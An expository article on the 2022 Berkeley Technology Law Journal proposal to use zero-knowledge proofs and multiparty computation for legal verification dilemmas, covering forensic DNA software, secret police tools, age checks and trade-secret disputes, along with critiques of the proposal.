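# Verification Dilemmas and Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Law: The Proposal of Bamberger, Canetti, Goldwasser, Wexler and Zimmerman

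## The problem the article names and how a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since 1985, but for most of that time the proofs were theoretical and too slow for complicated uses. They are now practical enough that the cryptocurrency Zcash uses them to keep payments private. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, a group of lawyers and cryptographers, proposed that courts, regulators and companies use them too.

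Five people wrote the article, which appeared in volume 37, number 1 of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Kenneth Bamberger and Rebecca Wexler were law professors at the University of California, Berkeley, and faculty directors of its Center for Law and Technology. Bamberger had written about what happens to public policy when officials build rules into software, and Wexler had written about trade secrecy in criminal cases. Evan Zimmerman had a law degree from Berkeley and had founded a company, Jovono. The cryptographers were Ran Canetti, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Shafi Goldwasser, who directed the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley and had invented zero-knowledge proofs with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. They wrote for lawyers, most of whom had never encountered zero-knowledge proofs. When they searched the legal literature in 2020, they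 found a few dozen mentions of the term and only two pieces that discussed it in any depth.

### The verification dilemma

Bamberger et al. call the problem a verification dilemma, a choice between revealing sensitive information to prove a fact and keeping the information secret but leaving the fact unproved. They examine this dilemma in four areas of law.

- People who need to prove one thing about themselves, such as being old enough to use a website, usually have to show who they are as well.
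- A firm that wants an investor or a buyer has to open up its code, customer lists or contracts before anyone has signed a deal, sometimes to a rival, as the data firm TargetSmart alleged in a 2018 lawsuit.
- Government agencies keep some algorithms secret so that nobody can game them, as with the US tax agency's methods for choosing whom to audit, and the public then cannot check that the algorithms are fair.
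- A company that sues over a stolen trade secret has to describe the secret to the very competitor it accuses.

Lawyers already have tools for all of these verification dilemmas, but Bamberger et al. object that most of the tools work only after the harm. A non-disclosure agreement lets a firm sue for damages once the other side has leaked its information, but it does not prevent the leak, bind outsiders who end up with the information, or make an honest reader forget what she has read. The injured firm also has to notice the misuse and be able to afford a lawsuit, which may force it to disclose still more. In other cases, typically where officials say that any disclosure would help people evade the law, courts often allow none, and the claim stays unchecked.

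Canetti drew the contrast more sharply in the abstract of a talk at Aarhus University based largely on the article. He wrote that lawyers accept that not all rights can be honoured and try to balance the harms, whereas cryptography makes it possible to honour every right at once. This is true only under certain conditions, which follow from how the proofs work.

### Three properties and a pine tree

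A zero-knowledge proof has two parties. The prover holds a secret and makes a claim about it, and the verifier checks the claim. Before 1985, researchers in this area worried mainly about dishonest provers. According to *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2014), an introduction for general readers by the cryptographer Matthew Green, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked what happens if the prover does not trust the verifier either, and how much the verifier learns beyond the fact that the claim is true. Their definition of a zero-knowledge proof has three parts.

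- Completeness: if the claim is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it, however the prover cheats, except with a probability so small that it does not matter in practice.
- Zero knowledge: however the verifier cheats, she learns nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true.

The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs defined "learns nothing" by comparing the verifier with someone who never meets the prover. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented in 1986, requires that for every efficient program a verifier might run, honest or not, there is another efficient program, the simulator, that has no contact with the prover. No efficient test may be able to tell the simulator's output from the verifier's output after a real conversation.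 The verifier then gains nothing from the conversation except confidence in the claim, because she could have simulated it herself.

Bamberger and colleagues illustrate all three properties with a story adapted from a book by the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A mathematician and her friend are walking in a forest, and the friend boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. In Aharoni's version, he announces 143,547. She pulls off a handful, asks how many are left, and checks that his two answers differ by the number in her hand. This is a good test, but it reveals the number of needles on the tree, which is the secret. In their version, the friend still looks at the tree before and after she takes a random handful, but he names only the number of needles hidden in her hand.

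If he really can count the needles, he subtracts and is right every time. This property is called completeness. If he is bluffing, he has to guess. If she is equally likely to take any number of needles from 1 to 200, his chance of guessing right is 1 in 200 once and 1 in 8 million three times in a row. The small chance that a bluff will succeed is what makes the test sound. He tells her only a number that she can count in her own hand, so she learns nothing about the tree, which makes the test zero-knowledge. She asks a random question that he can answer reliably only if his boast is true, without asking for details of his secret.

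### The three-colouring proof

The needles on a pine tree stay the same between two glances, but a dishonest prover could alter digital data after hearing the question. To prevent this, cryptographers use a commitment, a digital value that hides a piece of data and fixes it so that nobody can change it later. Bamberger et al. compare a commitment to a locked box that the prover hands over at once, giving the key later or not at all.

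To commit to data m, the prover picks a random number r, computes c = COM(m, r) with a public algorithm, and sends c to the verifier, keeping m and r secret. To open the commitment, he sends m and r, and the verifier recomputes COM(m, r) and checks that she gets c. The commitment c must reveal nothing about m, and the prover must have no feasible way to find two different values of m that fit the same c. One well-known version, by Torben Pedersen, is c = g^m · h^r mod p, where p is a large prime and g and h are public numbers. Without the random r, a verifier who knew that m was one of three colours could compute the commitment for each colour and see which one matched c.

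The best-known general zero-knowledge proof uses graph three-colouring. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and a valid three-colouring gives each dot one of three colours so that no line has the same colour at both ends. Anyone can check a colouring quickly, but finding one for a large graph can be practically impossible. In Green's example, the dots are mobile-phone towers, the lines join towers close enough to interfere with each other, and the colours are frequency bands. The network's owner hires Google to find a colouring. She will not pay until she knows that Google has one, and Google will not show it to her until she pays.

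Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's way out of this goes in rounds:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random. Every red dot might become blue, every blue dot purple and every purple dot red. A valid colouring stays valid.
2. He makes a separate commitment to the new colour of each dot and sends all the commitments to the verifier.
3. The verifier picks one line at random.
4. The prover opens the commitments for the two dots at the ends of that line, and no others.
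5. If the two colours are the same, the verifier rejects the claim. If they differ, the two of them go back to step 1, with a fresh shuffle and fresh commitments.

An honest prover passes every round. A false colouring has at least one bad line, so with E lines the verifier picks a bad one with probability at least 1/E in each round. With 1,000 lines, a false colouring passes one round with probability at most 0.999, two rounds with at most 0.998, and 1,000 rounds with at most about 0.37. After 20,000 rounds, the limit is 0.999 to the power 20,000, or about 2 in a billion. Green suggests E² rounds, a million in this case, which is far more than necessary.

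In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which she could have produced herself by drawing two crayons from a box of three. She can't piece the rounds together into a colouring, because the prover reshuffles the colours every time, so red in one round is unrelated to red in the next.

Green makes the argument rigorous by imagining a prover who has no valid colouring but has a time machine. He can rewind the verifier, much as an engineer restores a program to a saved state. He commits to random colours. Two times out of three, the line she picks has different colours at its ends, and he opens them. Otherwise he rewinds her to the start of the round and tries again with new colours. He needs one and a half attempts per round on average, and the final record looks like that of an honest proof. This prover is the simulator that the definition requires. Anything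 a verifier could extract from an honest proof, she could also extract from the fake, which was made without any knowledge of a valid colouring. The protocol remains sound because a prover cannot actually rewind the verifier.

Anyone can fake such a record, which is awkward for lawyers. A verifier who has sat through all 20,000 rounds cannot convince a judge by playing back a recording, because the judge, unlike her, does not know that she chose the lines at random.

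### Why any mechanical check will do

The proof about coloured dots matters in legal disputes because other questions can be put in the same form. Suppose a computer program can check a claim by reading the hidden data and outputting 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For the claim that 77 is the product of two primes, the hidden data are 7 and 11, and the program checks that both are prime and that their product is 77. For the claim that an encrypted number lies between 18 and 120, the program uses the hidden decryption key to decrypt the number and checks that it is in that range. Both parties know the program, and only the data stay secret.

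The translation comes from work by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s. Any such program breaks down into tiny operations on ones and zeros, and for each operation one can draw a small cluster of dots and lines that has a valid colouring only if the operation was done correctly. The clusters join into one large graph, which has a valid three-colouring exactly when some hidden data would make the program output 1. A prover who has such data can turn it into a colouring and then run the rounds described above. Goldreich and colleagues used this to show that every claim whose proof a computer can check efficiently also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. Cryptographers believe that it does, but nobody has proved it.

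A zero-knowledge proof can therefore establish any claim that a program can check against digital data, but no other kind. For example, it can prove that a payroll has no pay gap above two per cent, but it can't prove that the payroll is fair until someone has defined fairness in code.

The colouring proof is impractical for a real payroll because the graph would be enormous and need a huge number of rounds. Bamberger and colleagues concede that the general methods often take too much computing power, but point to faster proofs that cryptographers have built for particular claims: that two encrypted documents are equal, that a set of hidden numbers has a certain average, or that an item is on a list.

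The article also describes a second general method, which replaces graphs with commitments that the verifier can combine without opening them. In Pedersen's scheme, for example, multiplying a commitment to m₁ (with key r₁) by a commitment to m₂ (with key r₂) gives a commitment to m₁ + m₂, with key r₁ + r₂. Addition alone cannot express every program, but some simple operations can, such as NAND, which takes two bits and outputs 0 only if both are 1. The article credits Jens Groth, Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai with commitments that allow NAND. The prover commits to each bit of his data. The verifier then runs the check on the locked boxes, combining them step by step until a single box holds the program's output. The prover combines his keys in the same order and sends her the key to that last box. If she finds a 1 inside, the data passed, and every other box is still locked.

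### Proofs without a conversation, and secrets in several hands

In the box method, only the prover sends messages, so he can put the commitments and the final key into one message and post it for anyone to check at any time. Cryptographers call this a non-interactive proof. It removes the difficulty with the judge, and it suits a government agency that wants to convince the whole public without interacting with each person.

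The drawback is that the prover and verifiers must agree beforehand on a string of random values that they all trust. In the box method, the string contains the numbers that define the boxes, such as g and h in Pedersen's scheme. If the prover chose h as a power of g and only he knew the exponent, he could open any commitment to any value, and his proofs would be worthless. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority, a physical process or the parties themselves could generate the string, which can then be used for any number of proofs. Engineers now often avoid the trusted authority by deriving the random values from a public hash function, a standard scrambling algorithm whose output nobody can control.

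A later result may further reduce what a zero-knowledge proof requires. An old theorem shows that, for any claim that is hard to check unaided, a true zero-knowledge proof needs either a conversation or an agreed string. Ilango (2025), in *Godel in Cryptography*, got around this by slightly loosening the definition, to proofs that are "effectively" zero-knowledge. The Institute for Advanced Study, where Ilango is a researcher, explains in *A Cryptography Breakthrough Rooted in Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) that these proofs match the security of the originals in practice. Sahai, who had no part in the work, told Hall, a reporter for *Scientific American*, that it was the most consequential paper on zero-knowledge proofs in at least a decade. The advance is theoretical so far, and it came too late for the 2022 article to draw on.

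A different difficulty arises when no single party holds the whole secret. Two companies in a trade secret case each have a formula, the court wants to know whether the formulas match, and neither company can prove anything about the other's. For such cases, "Verification Dilemmas and Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Law" proposes multiparty computation, a method by which parties who each hold a secret compute an agreed result without showing one another their secrets. It is meant to replace a hypothetical trusted person who would collect all the secrets, announce the result and reveal nothing else.

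Addition is the easiest case. Three firms want to know their total wage bill without revealing their own figures. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other firms. Each firm then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. These three sums add up to the total wage bill, and no firm has seen enough to work out another's figure. Cryptographers have protocols of this kind for any computation.

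Without a further check, a firm could spoil the result by announcing a wrong sum. The standard remedy is to attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message, showing that the sender computed it correctly from its secret and the messages it had received. Goldreich, in *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation*, counts this use of proofs among the main effects of the 1986 result. The proofs do not detect a false wage bill entered at the start.

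### From the mathematics to a legal procedure

Bamberger and colleagues turn this into a three-step workflow. The steps are easy to follow in one of their passing examples, in which an employer wants to show staff that it pays men and women equitably without disclosing anyone's salary.

First, the prover and the verifier agree on a record that fixes which hidden data the proof is about. The authors call this record a base document, and it is usually a commitment. The employer commits to its payroll database and gives the staff the commitment.

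Next, they agree on the check program, a public program that reads the hidden data and outputs "ok" if the data have the agreed properties. For the payroll, it might compare average pay for men and women within each grade and output "ok" if no gap exceeds two per cent. The parties have to settle the grades, the threshold and the treatment of bonuses at this stage, because the proof covers only what is in the program.

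Then they run the proof. The verifier's software takes the base document and the check program, and the prover's software takes both of these and the payroll. The two exchange messages, or the prover sends a single message if the proof is non-interactive. The verifier's software then accepts or rejects the proof.

If it accepts, the staff know that the data behind the commitment pass the check, but not yet that those data are the payroll. An employer could invent a database of equal salaries, commit to it, and give a valid proof about it. The authors raise this point in their introduction, their description of the workflow, and their discussion of policy. The mathematics can guarantee that a base document fixes exactly one set of data, but not that these are the data at issue. If they are not, the authors write, the result of the proof is meaningless.

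That link has to come from people and institutions. The authors list attestation by a third party, existing records, audits, and court orders or perjury laws that punish a false statement. For the payroll, an outside auditor could compare the committed database with the employer's bank transfers. The employer would have to trust the auditor with the salaries, but only one auditor would need to see them, and only once. The employer could then prove further facts about the same payroll against the same commitment, though both sides must keep in mind that each new fact narrows down what is still hidden.

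## Secret forensic software in criminal trials

Crime laboratories often find DNA from several people in one sample. In 2008, the New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner began developing the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program for analyzing such mixtures. FST calculates how much more likely the laboratory's measurements are if the mixture contains a suspect's DNA than if it does not. The office presented FST repeatedly to a subcommittee of the state's Commission on Forensic Science, won approval, and began using it in criminal cases in 2011.

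Bamberger and colleagues use FST to show what can go wrong when such a program is secret. The office called FST "proprietary" and refused to show defence lawyers the source code or give their experts a working copy to test. State judges admitted FST's results anyway, relying on the commission's approval and the office's own validation studies.

In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court for the Southern District of New York held that the office had no legitimate proprietary interest in withholding the code. She ordered its disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see or use information from a case. A defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, then read the code and found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without notifying the user. The publications on FST's method did not clearly describe this function, and Adams argued that someone must have added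 it after the validation studies and the approval. If he was right, courts had for years admitted results from a program that no regulator had approved, and thousands of cases were open to question.

Bamberger et al. think the office had no good reason for secrecy, so they do not count FST as a true verification dilemma. Where secrecy is unjustified, they write, "there should be no secret at all". They still use the case as a model for programs that would stop working if everyone knew their methods, such as software that flags insider trading or finds child abuse images online. Courts generally defer to the government's claims that it must keep such programs secret, so an unannounced change like the one Adams described could stay hidden indefinitely.

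### Proving which program ran

In an appendix, Bamberger and colleagues describe how a prosecutor could use a zero-knowledge proof with a program like FST, assuming the program had to stay secret.

1. The regulator prepares a document, X, containing the approved program and a cover letter which states that the program passed the regulator's tests.
2. The regulator signs X digitally. A digital signature, S, is a number that only the holder of a private key can feasibly compute. Anyone with the matching public key, V, can run a procedure Ver(V, X, S), which outputs 1 only if the regulator signed exactly this document.
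3. The prosecution runs the program on the evidence, D, and reports the result, T. With T, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that a document X and a signature S exist that meet three conditions: X includes the cover letter, Ver(V, X, S) = 1, and the program in X outputs T when it runs on D.
4. The court and the defendant check the proof with their own software.

The three conditions make up the check program. Everyone knows V, D and T, while X and S stay hidden. All three conditions must concern the same X. Otherwise, the prosecution could pair a valid signature on the approved program with a result from some other program. The signature has to stay hidden too, because anyone who had it could use Ver to check guesses at the program.

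Suppose that, after the regulator has signed the program, a programmer at the laboratory adds a function that discards data. On the evidence in one case, the signed program outputs 40, meaning that the measurements are 40 times more likely if the suspect contributed. The altered program outputs 4,000. The prosecution cannot prove the 4,000, because the altered program has no valid signature and the signed program gives a different answer. In another case, the function may make no difference, and both versions output 40. The prosecution can then run the signed version and prove the 40, and the change has not harmed the defendant. The proof therefore stops an unapproved change whenever the change affects the result, without any defendant first having to win a dispute over source code.

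Courts and regulators also face the question of whether the software running in a car or voting machine is the approved version. Bamberger et al. credit Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll with proposing zero-knowledge proofs for such software in 2017.

The statement in step 3 is only that some signed program gave the result. If the regulator has signed several versions of a program, a prosecutor could try each one and report the most damaging number. The parties could prevent this by naming the version in the public statement, which would reveal nothing about the code.

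### What the proof would miss

If FST had contained the function that discarded data from the start, and the regulator had approved the program without noticing, every proof would have passed. The defendant would have learned that the approved program produced the number, but not whether the number was right. Such a proof also cannot detect a contaminated sample or a mislabelled tube, because it starts from the data the laboratory recorded.

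A different proof could help test whether the program is sound. Bamberger and colleagues say it might be relatively simple to prove that a hidden algorithm reaches a certain accuracy on a given dataset. For example, the regulator could prepare 1,000 mixtures whose contributors it already knows, and the prosecution could prove that the signed program wrongly implicates someone in no more than two of them. But this would be weak evidence of the program's accuracy on mixtures unlike those in the test, such as samples with more contributors or less DNA.

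It is also hard to write a check for a problem that nobody has thought of. Adams found the function that discarded data by reading the FST code. A zero-knowledge proof would probably have missed it, because the proof would have covered only the properties that the parties had agreed on beforehand, and nobody outside the office knew to ask about such a function. Bamberger et al. recognise this risk and suggest asking, before a proof replaces full disclosure, whether the change would cause a "loss of serendipitous value".

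*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), which Wexler co-wrote, is about this second problem, whether the software that produces evidence works well. Vendors have used trade secret law to block defence requests for source code and contract law to bar independent audits. The paper gives this as one explanation for the shortage of independent, peer-reviewed validation studies. It argues that judges should at least not extend trade secret law to keep relevant information about such software from the defence. A proof that the approved program ran would not fix the shortage of validation studies, because outside experts still could not examine the program.

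### How exactly to define the approved program

Even the narrower question of which program ran depends on what counts as the same program. When the regulator approved FST, it did not say whether the office could fix a bug or recompile the code for a different operating system without new approval. Under guidance for forensic software, "significant" or "core" changes require new validation, but experts often disagree about which changes those are. According to Bamberger et al., unidentified employees of the office apparently made that judgment in practice.

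With a signed document, the regulator has to settle this in advance, and the appendix describes several ways. The regulator could specify the program in a language such as Rust, which offers guarantees that a program will behave consistently on different machines. The laboratory could then change computers without a new approval. The regulator could instead use a more flexible language, such as C++, Java or Python, and also list the libraries (ready-made pieces of code) that the program may use when it runs. The strictest option is to sign one executable file for one configuration of a real or virtual machine. The prosecution would then need a new approval for every new machine.

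Bamberger and colleagues advise the regulator to include in the description every detail that matters to the program's adequacy and leave out the rest, which is difficult. If the regulator thinks a library is irrelevant and leaves it unspecified, the laboratory can replace it with one that rounds numbers differently. But even a harmless security update invalidates the approval if the description specifies everything, and laboratories may then put off updates they need. The description must also be precise enough for a computer to run, or the third condition of the proof has no definite meaning.

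Bamberger and his co-authors see a benefit in having to make this choice, because it moves a policy decision from the employees who maintain the software to the regulator, who is supposed to make it. A regulator could do much of this without a zero-knowledge proof by defining the approved version and requiring a new approval for any other. The proof adds a way for a defendant to check that the laboratory used an approved version.

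### A prototype for hidden police software

In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a prototype for a different kind of secret program. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote the original article. They started from real court cases in which investigators had collected evidence with a modified version of peer-to-peer software, which lets people on a network download files directly from one another's computers. Investigators join the network with their own version and want to hide how it works so that suspects cannot evade it.

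One such case is *United States v. Anthony Espinoza Gonzales*, in the US District Court for the District of Arizona. The FBI used a program called Torrential Downpour in the investigation. Prosecutors charged Gonzales with distributing child pornography on eight occasions in December 2016 and January 2017 and possessing it in February 2017. He asked the court to make the government hand over material about the software, and the court granted only part of his request. Judges now settle such disputes case by case under the law of evidentiary privilege, and Bitan et al. report that judges often express frustration at this.

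Under the proposal, law enforcement would build a proof mechanism into the software. If a defence expert later challenged the evidence, the government could answer in full and the expert could verify the answer independently, while the software stayed secret. For example, the expert might ask whether the software had opened folders that the suspect had not shared, which could be an illegal search.

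This goes further than the appendix on FST, where the prosecution proves one fixed statement about an approved program, because here the expert's challenges determine what the government has to prove. But the government has to commit to the program before the investigation. Otherwise, it could wait until the expert raised a problem and then commit to a version that didn't have it. The mechanism therefore does little for defendants in cases where investigators used software without first committing to it.

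Bitan and colleagues presented the work at a computer science and law symposium in Washington in November 2022. Their prototype shows that the mechanism is technically feasible, but not that police would adopt it or judges would accept it. They also consider how the existence of such a mechanism might affect the law in cases where nobody has used it. For instance, a defence lawyer could argue that police who chose not to make their software verifiable should find it harder to claim that secrecy was unavoidable.

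Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) chose the paper as an example of good work in *SoK*, a survey of research that combines computer science and law. They say the accused has a right to "confront evidence", meaning to see what the accuser has and assess how reliable it is, and that the mechanism reconciles this right with police secrecy. Bitan et al. say only that zero-knowledge proofs "could help to mitigate this dilemma". This more careful wording fits better, since an expert who can ask questions about a program still cannot read it as Adams read FST.

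### Whether courts can honour every right

In a talk at Aarhus University, Canetti claimed that cryptography makes it possible to honour every right at once. This applies only when both the secrecy and the demand for openness are justified. A court must therefore first decide whether the secrecy is justified, and a zero-knowledge proof does not help it make that decision.

*Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler, 2025) examines the rule that lets police and prosecutors use the results of a secret method in court without telling the defence how the method works. Federal courts have cited this privilege in more than 1,100 opinions over forty years. The privilege exists because some methods stop working once criminals know about them. Wexler does not dismiss that reason, but she objects that judges have made it the test for whether the privilege applies. Almost any investigative method would work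 less well if everybody knew about it, so the test excludes very little.

Wexler proposes that judges ask how much disclosure in court would add to the risk of a leak. To find out, a judge would ask what conditions the police themselves had placed on access to the information. The police can answer in open court without revealing the method, and their answer helps expose mistaken or exaggerated claims. If they shared the information freely, they can hardly claim that showing it to one more person under court supervision would ruin the method. Wexler argues that even if they guarded it carefully, the judge should order disclosure by default whenever a protective order can match or exceed their safeguards.

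Wexler does not mention zero-knowledge proofs in the article's abstract or section headings, although she had co-written two papers about them three years earlier. Her proposal still affects how often courts would need them. A defence expert who examined the FST code under a protective order found something that no prepared question would have revealed. Where such an order is safe enough, it gives the defence more than a proof would. A zero-knowledge proof is most useful where the court cannot match the police's safeguards and would otherwise allow no disclosure. If police could offer a proof before the judge considered a protective order, the judge might accept the proof in place of disclosure that the order would have made safe.

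Neither option helps defendants who do not know that a secret method exists, because they cannot ask for a proof about it. One of Wexler's examples is the Stingray, a device that tricks nearby phones into giving up information. For more than a decade, police across the United States hid their use of Stingrays while relying in court on evidence from them. Some officers lied about the technology in hearings, and prosecutors sometimes dropped cases when judges ordered them to disclose details. The secret came out because a defendant without a lawyer spent years in prison researching the police department that had used the device on him.

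Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a legal scholar, makes a broader objection in the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*. She writes that technical ways of making algorithms accountable are essential but "not substitutes for transparency law itself". The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request government records without giving a reason, because Congress wanted the public to be able to scrutinise agencies. Bloch-Wehba criticises an influential article by Kroll and colleagues for a narrower idea of accountability, in which an agency can keep much secret as long as it can reassure the people affected that it followed the rules. Kroll and colleagues recommended zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose, and Bamberger and colleagues build on their work.

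The objection applies to the procedure for an FST-like program. A defendant would learn that the laboratory ran the program the regulator approved, but the public would not learn how it works or gain any say in whether the laboratory should use it. Bloch-Wehba would address the secrecy itself, for instance by having agencies consider a software vendor's openness as well as its price and require data sharing as a condition of contracts. She concedes that freedom of information law is a weak tool for this, since it often does not cover code that a private vendor controls.

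Bamberger et al. accept part of her argument, though they do not answer the essay itself. Citing another of her papers, they say that the public has an interest in democratic oversight of forensic technology. For government programs, they say that deciding what to prove may require a broader discussion that includes the people affected. They also argue that zero-knowledge proofs encourage this discussion, because a regulator has to write down exactly what it approved and what a program must satisfy. That is a fair point, but a regulator could write the check program in secret and the proofs would work just as well, so the public would still need a legal right to take part.

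## Age checks, business deals and trade secret disputes

Zero-knowledge proofs raise fewer questions about public oversight when used in private dealings. The simplest case is an age check. A visitor who uploads her driving licence to show a website that she is over 18 also gives it her name and date of birth, which hackers may later steal.

Cryptographers call the alternative an anonymous credential. A body that already knows the visitor's age, such as a government office or a bank, signs a digital record of her date of birth and sends it to her phone. The phone then proves to a website that it holds a record with a valid signature from an accepted issuer, and that the date in the record is at least 18 years ago. The website learns only that both statements are true. The issuer's signature also gives the website reason to trust the hidden date, as the auditor did in the payroll example,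 but it cannot show who is holding the phone.

Bamberger and colleagues consider this the area where zero-knowledge proofs have advanced furthest. The same method can prove that someone is an EU citizen without revealing which country she comes from. Designers can also choose whether a website may recognise a returning visitor.

### Age checks in use

Age checks have become much more common since the article appeared. Barnett, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) that about half of US states had some kind of age-verification law by August 2026. In September, the European Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media. The act would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services, Burt reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope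 for tiered age assurance* (2026).

The Commission has built a free app for these checks. According to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026), a user proves her age once to an issuer approved by her country, such as a bank or a post office. The app then gives each website a yes or a no. The issuer does not learn which website requested the check, and each proof works only once, so websites cannot use it to track her. Seven countries were piloting the app in September 2026, and the Commission expected to make it available across the EU by the end of the year.

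Reuters does not mention zero-knowledge proofs, and an app could have these features without them. An issuer could sign a batch of single-use tokens, each stating only that the holder is over 18. In the simplest version, though, the issuer and a website could compare records and match a token to the person who received it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the website never sees the signature, so it has nothing to match. In *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (2025), Stapelberg announced that Google had made its code for such proofs public, building on a partnership with the German banking group Sparkasse to support age checks in the EU.

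Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the browser company Brave, set out their objections to zero-knowledge age checks in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* in November 2025. Some of their objections concern the proofs themselves. Many protocols that their designers call zero-knowledge do not meet the formal definition, so they may leak data or accept forgeries. The check program can also misread the record if it does not confirm that the number comes from the main age field, rather than from another field where a dishonest user has placed a number that would pass.

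Several proofs together can reveal more than any one of them. In an example from Celi and colleagues, a user proves that she is between 20 and 22, then proves two months later that she is over 21. The first proof leaves 24 months of possible birth dates, and the second cuts this to 14. A website that can link the two proofs, and also knows her location and which government issued her credential, may be able to identify her.

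Better cryptography would do less to address their objections to the issuers. Websites tend to accept credentials from only a few highly trusted bodies, and about 850 million people have no formal identification to show those bodies. An issuer that can cancel a credential can shut someone out of websites, perhaps over an unpaid fine or because of what she publishes. If websites have to check with the issuer that a credential is still valid, the issuer also learns which websites she visits.

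The AVP Association, which represents the age-check industry, answered such criticism in its reply to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It argued that zero-knowledge proofs do not require a single issuer or a central system, and that a good design can stop issuers from tracking people. In its view, the risks come from choices about design and governance. That is largely right, but the people who have to prove their age do not make those choices.

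### TargetSmart and Arrow's paradox

When two firms negotiate a deal, what is for sale is often a secret. TargetSmart and its rival Catalist supplied voter data and software to most Democratic federal campaigns, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Democratic Data Giants Set For Courtroom Showdown*. In a complaint of June 2018, TargetSmart alleged that GHP, a Boston investment firm, had approached it about funding a partnership or merger. TargetSmart and GHP signed a non-disclosure agreement. TargetSmart then handed over the code behind two of its products, along with information about its clients and its agreements with vendors, although it thought GHP was asking for more than it needed to value the business.

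GHP later revealed that it was working for Catalist. TargetSmart broke off the talks, demanded its information back, and accused GHP of passing trade secrets to Catalist. According to the law firm Orrick in *When Friend Turns Foe* (2018), GHP and Catalist insisted they had destroyed the information, but TargetSmart did not believe them.

In February 2019, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Catalist and transferred the case to Washington, DC, according to Midpage's summary of *TargetSmart Holdings LLC v. GHP* (2019). The ruling came more than seven months after TargetSmart sued and did not decide whether anyone had misused the information.

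The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, but once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. A patent solves this problem for some inventions, because the seller can show the invention and still own it. Much of what firms reveal in negotiations, such as prices and contract terms, has no comparable protection. Venture capital funds usually refuse even to sign non-disclosure agreements, because they look at several similar companies at once and do not want to be accused of stealing an idea. Bamberger and colleagues add that firms may respond by doing work in-house that they could otherwise have done with a partner.

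A zero-knowledge proof lets the seller prove facts about the information before handing it over. For example, a firm could commit to its contracts and prove that it has more than 500 customers and a profit margin between 20 and 25 per cent. GHP could have given TargetSmart a list of 1,000 voters whose addresses GHP had already checked, and asked for a proof that TargetSmart's hidden database had at least 950 of them right. GHP would then have had some evidence of the database's quality without seeing the code or the rest of the data.

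This would have been most useful early in the talks, when TargetSmart did not yet know whom it was dealing with. A buyer who wants to maintain the code herself must see it eventually, but she can wait until she has signed and paid. The method is less useful for a secret whose value nobody can express as a test, such as an idea for a new kind of business. It also does not suit manufacturing processes and other secrets that are hard to digitize.

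Sometimes both firms have secrets. Bamberger and colleagues give the example of two health companies that are considering a merger and want to know how similar their patients are. Privacy and competition law may prevent them from exchanging records, and a trusted outsider would be expensive and would see both sets of records. Multiparty computation would avoid both problems by letting the companies compute the similarity without showing their records to anyone else.

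Later work extends the idea to contracts already signed. In *zk-agreements* (2025), Liu and Green describe a system in which a buyer and seller turn their contract into code, post a commitment to it on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and lock up the money. An evaluator enters data about what the parties did into a secure chip, which calculates what share of the contract the seller has fulfilled. If that share is 80 per cent of a $1,000 contract, a zero-knowledge proof releases $800 to the seller and $200 to the buyer without revealing the terms. In their worked example, a rental deposit, somebody would still have to inspect the flat.

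### A dispute over a customer list

Suppose a company accuses a competitor of stealing its customer database. The plaintiff has 10,000 names, the defendant has 8,000, and 6,200 names are on both lists, though neither side knows this yet. Bamberger and colleagues assume that the defendant could have obtained the plaintiff's names only by taking them, so the court needs to know only how many names the lists share. They describe three ways to find that number.

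| Arrangement | What the plaintiff learns | What the defendant learns |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff commits to its list, the defendant reveals its own, and the plaintiff proves the overlap | All 8,000 of the defendant's names, including 1,800 new ones | That 6,200 names match |
| The defendant commits to its list, the plaintiff reveals its own, and the defendant proves the overlap | That 6,200 names match | All 10,000 of the plaintiff's names, including 3,800 new ones |
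| Both commit to their lists and use multiparty computation to produce the proof | That 6,200 names match | That 6,200 names match |

The second arrangement could seriously harm an honest plaintiff, because it gives a suspected thief the 3,800 names he does not already have. The third protects both sides but takes more computation. The court and the parties would have to choose between them.

The order of the steps also matters. In the first arrangement, the plaintiff commits before it sees the defendant's list, so it cannot add the defendant's names to its own list and then claim that he stole them. But the plaintiff could still pad its list beforehand with every likely customer in the industry, and the defendant could delete the stolen names from his before committing. As with the payroll, the court would need other evidence, such as dated backups, that the lists are genuine.

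The plaintiff cannot learn from a single count of 6,200 which of its customers the defendant has, but it can find out by asking further questions. Suppose it asks how many of the shared customers are in Ohio, and then how many of those have more than 500 employees. If the plaintiff has only one such customer and the answer is one, it has identified a name on the defendant's list. With enough questions, it could reconstruct all 6,200 shared names.

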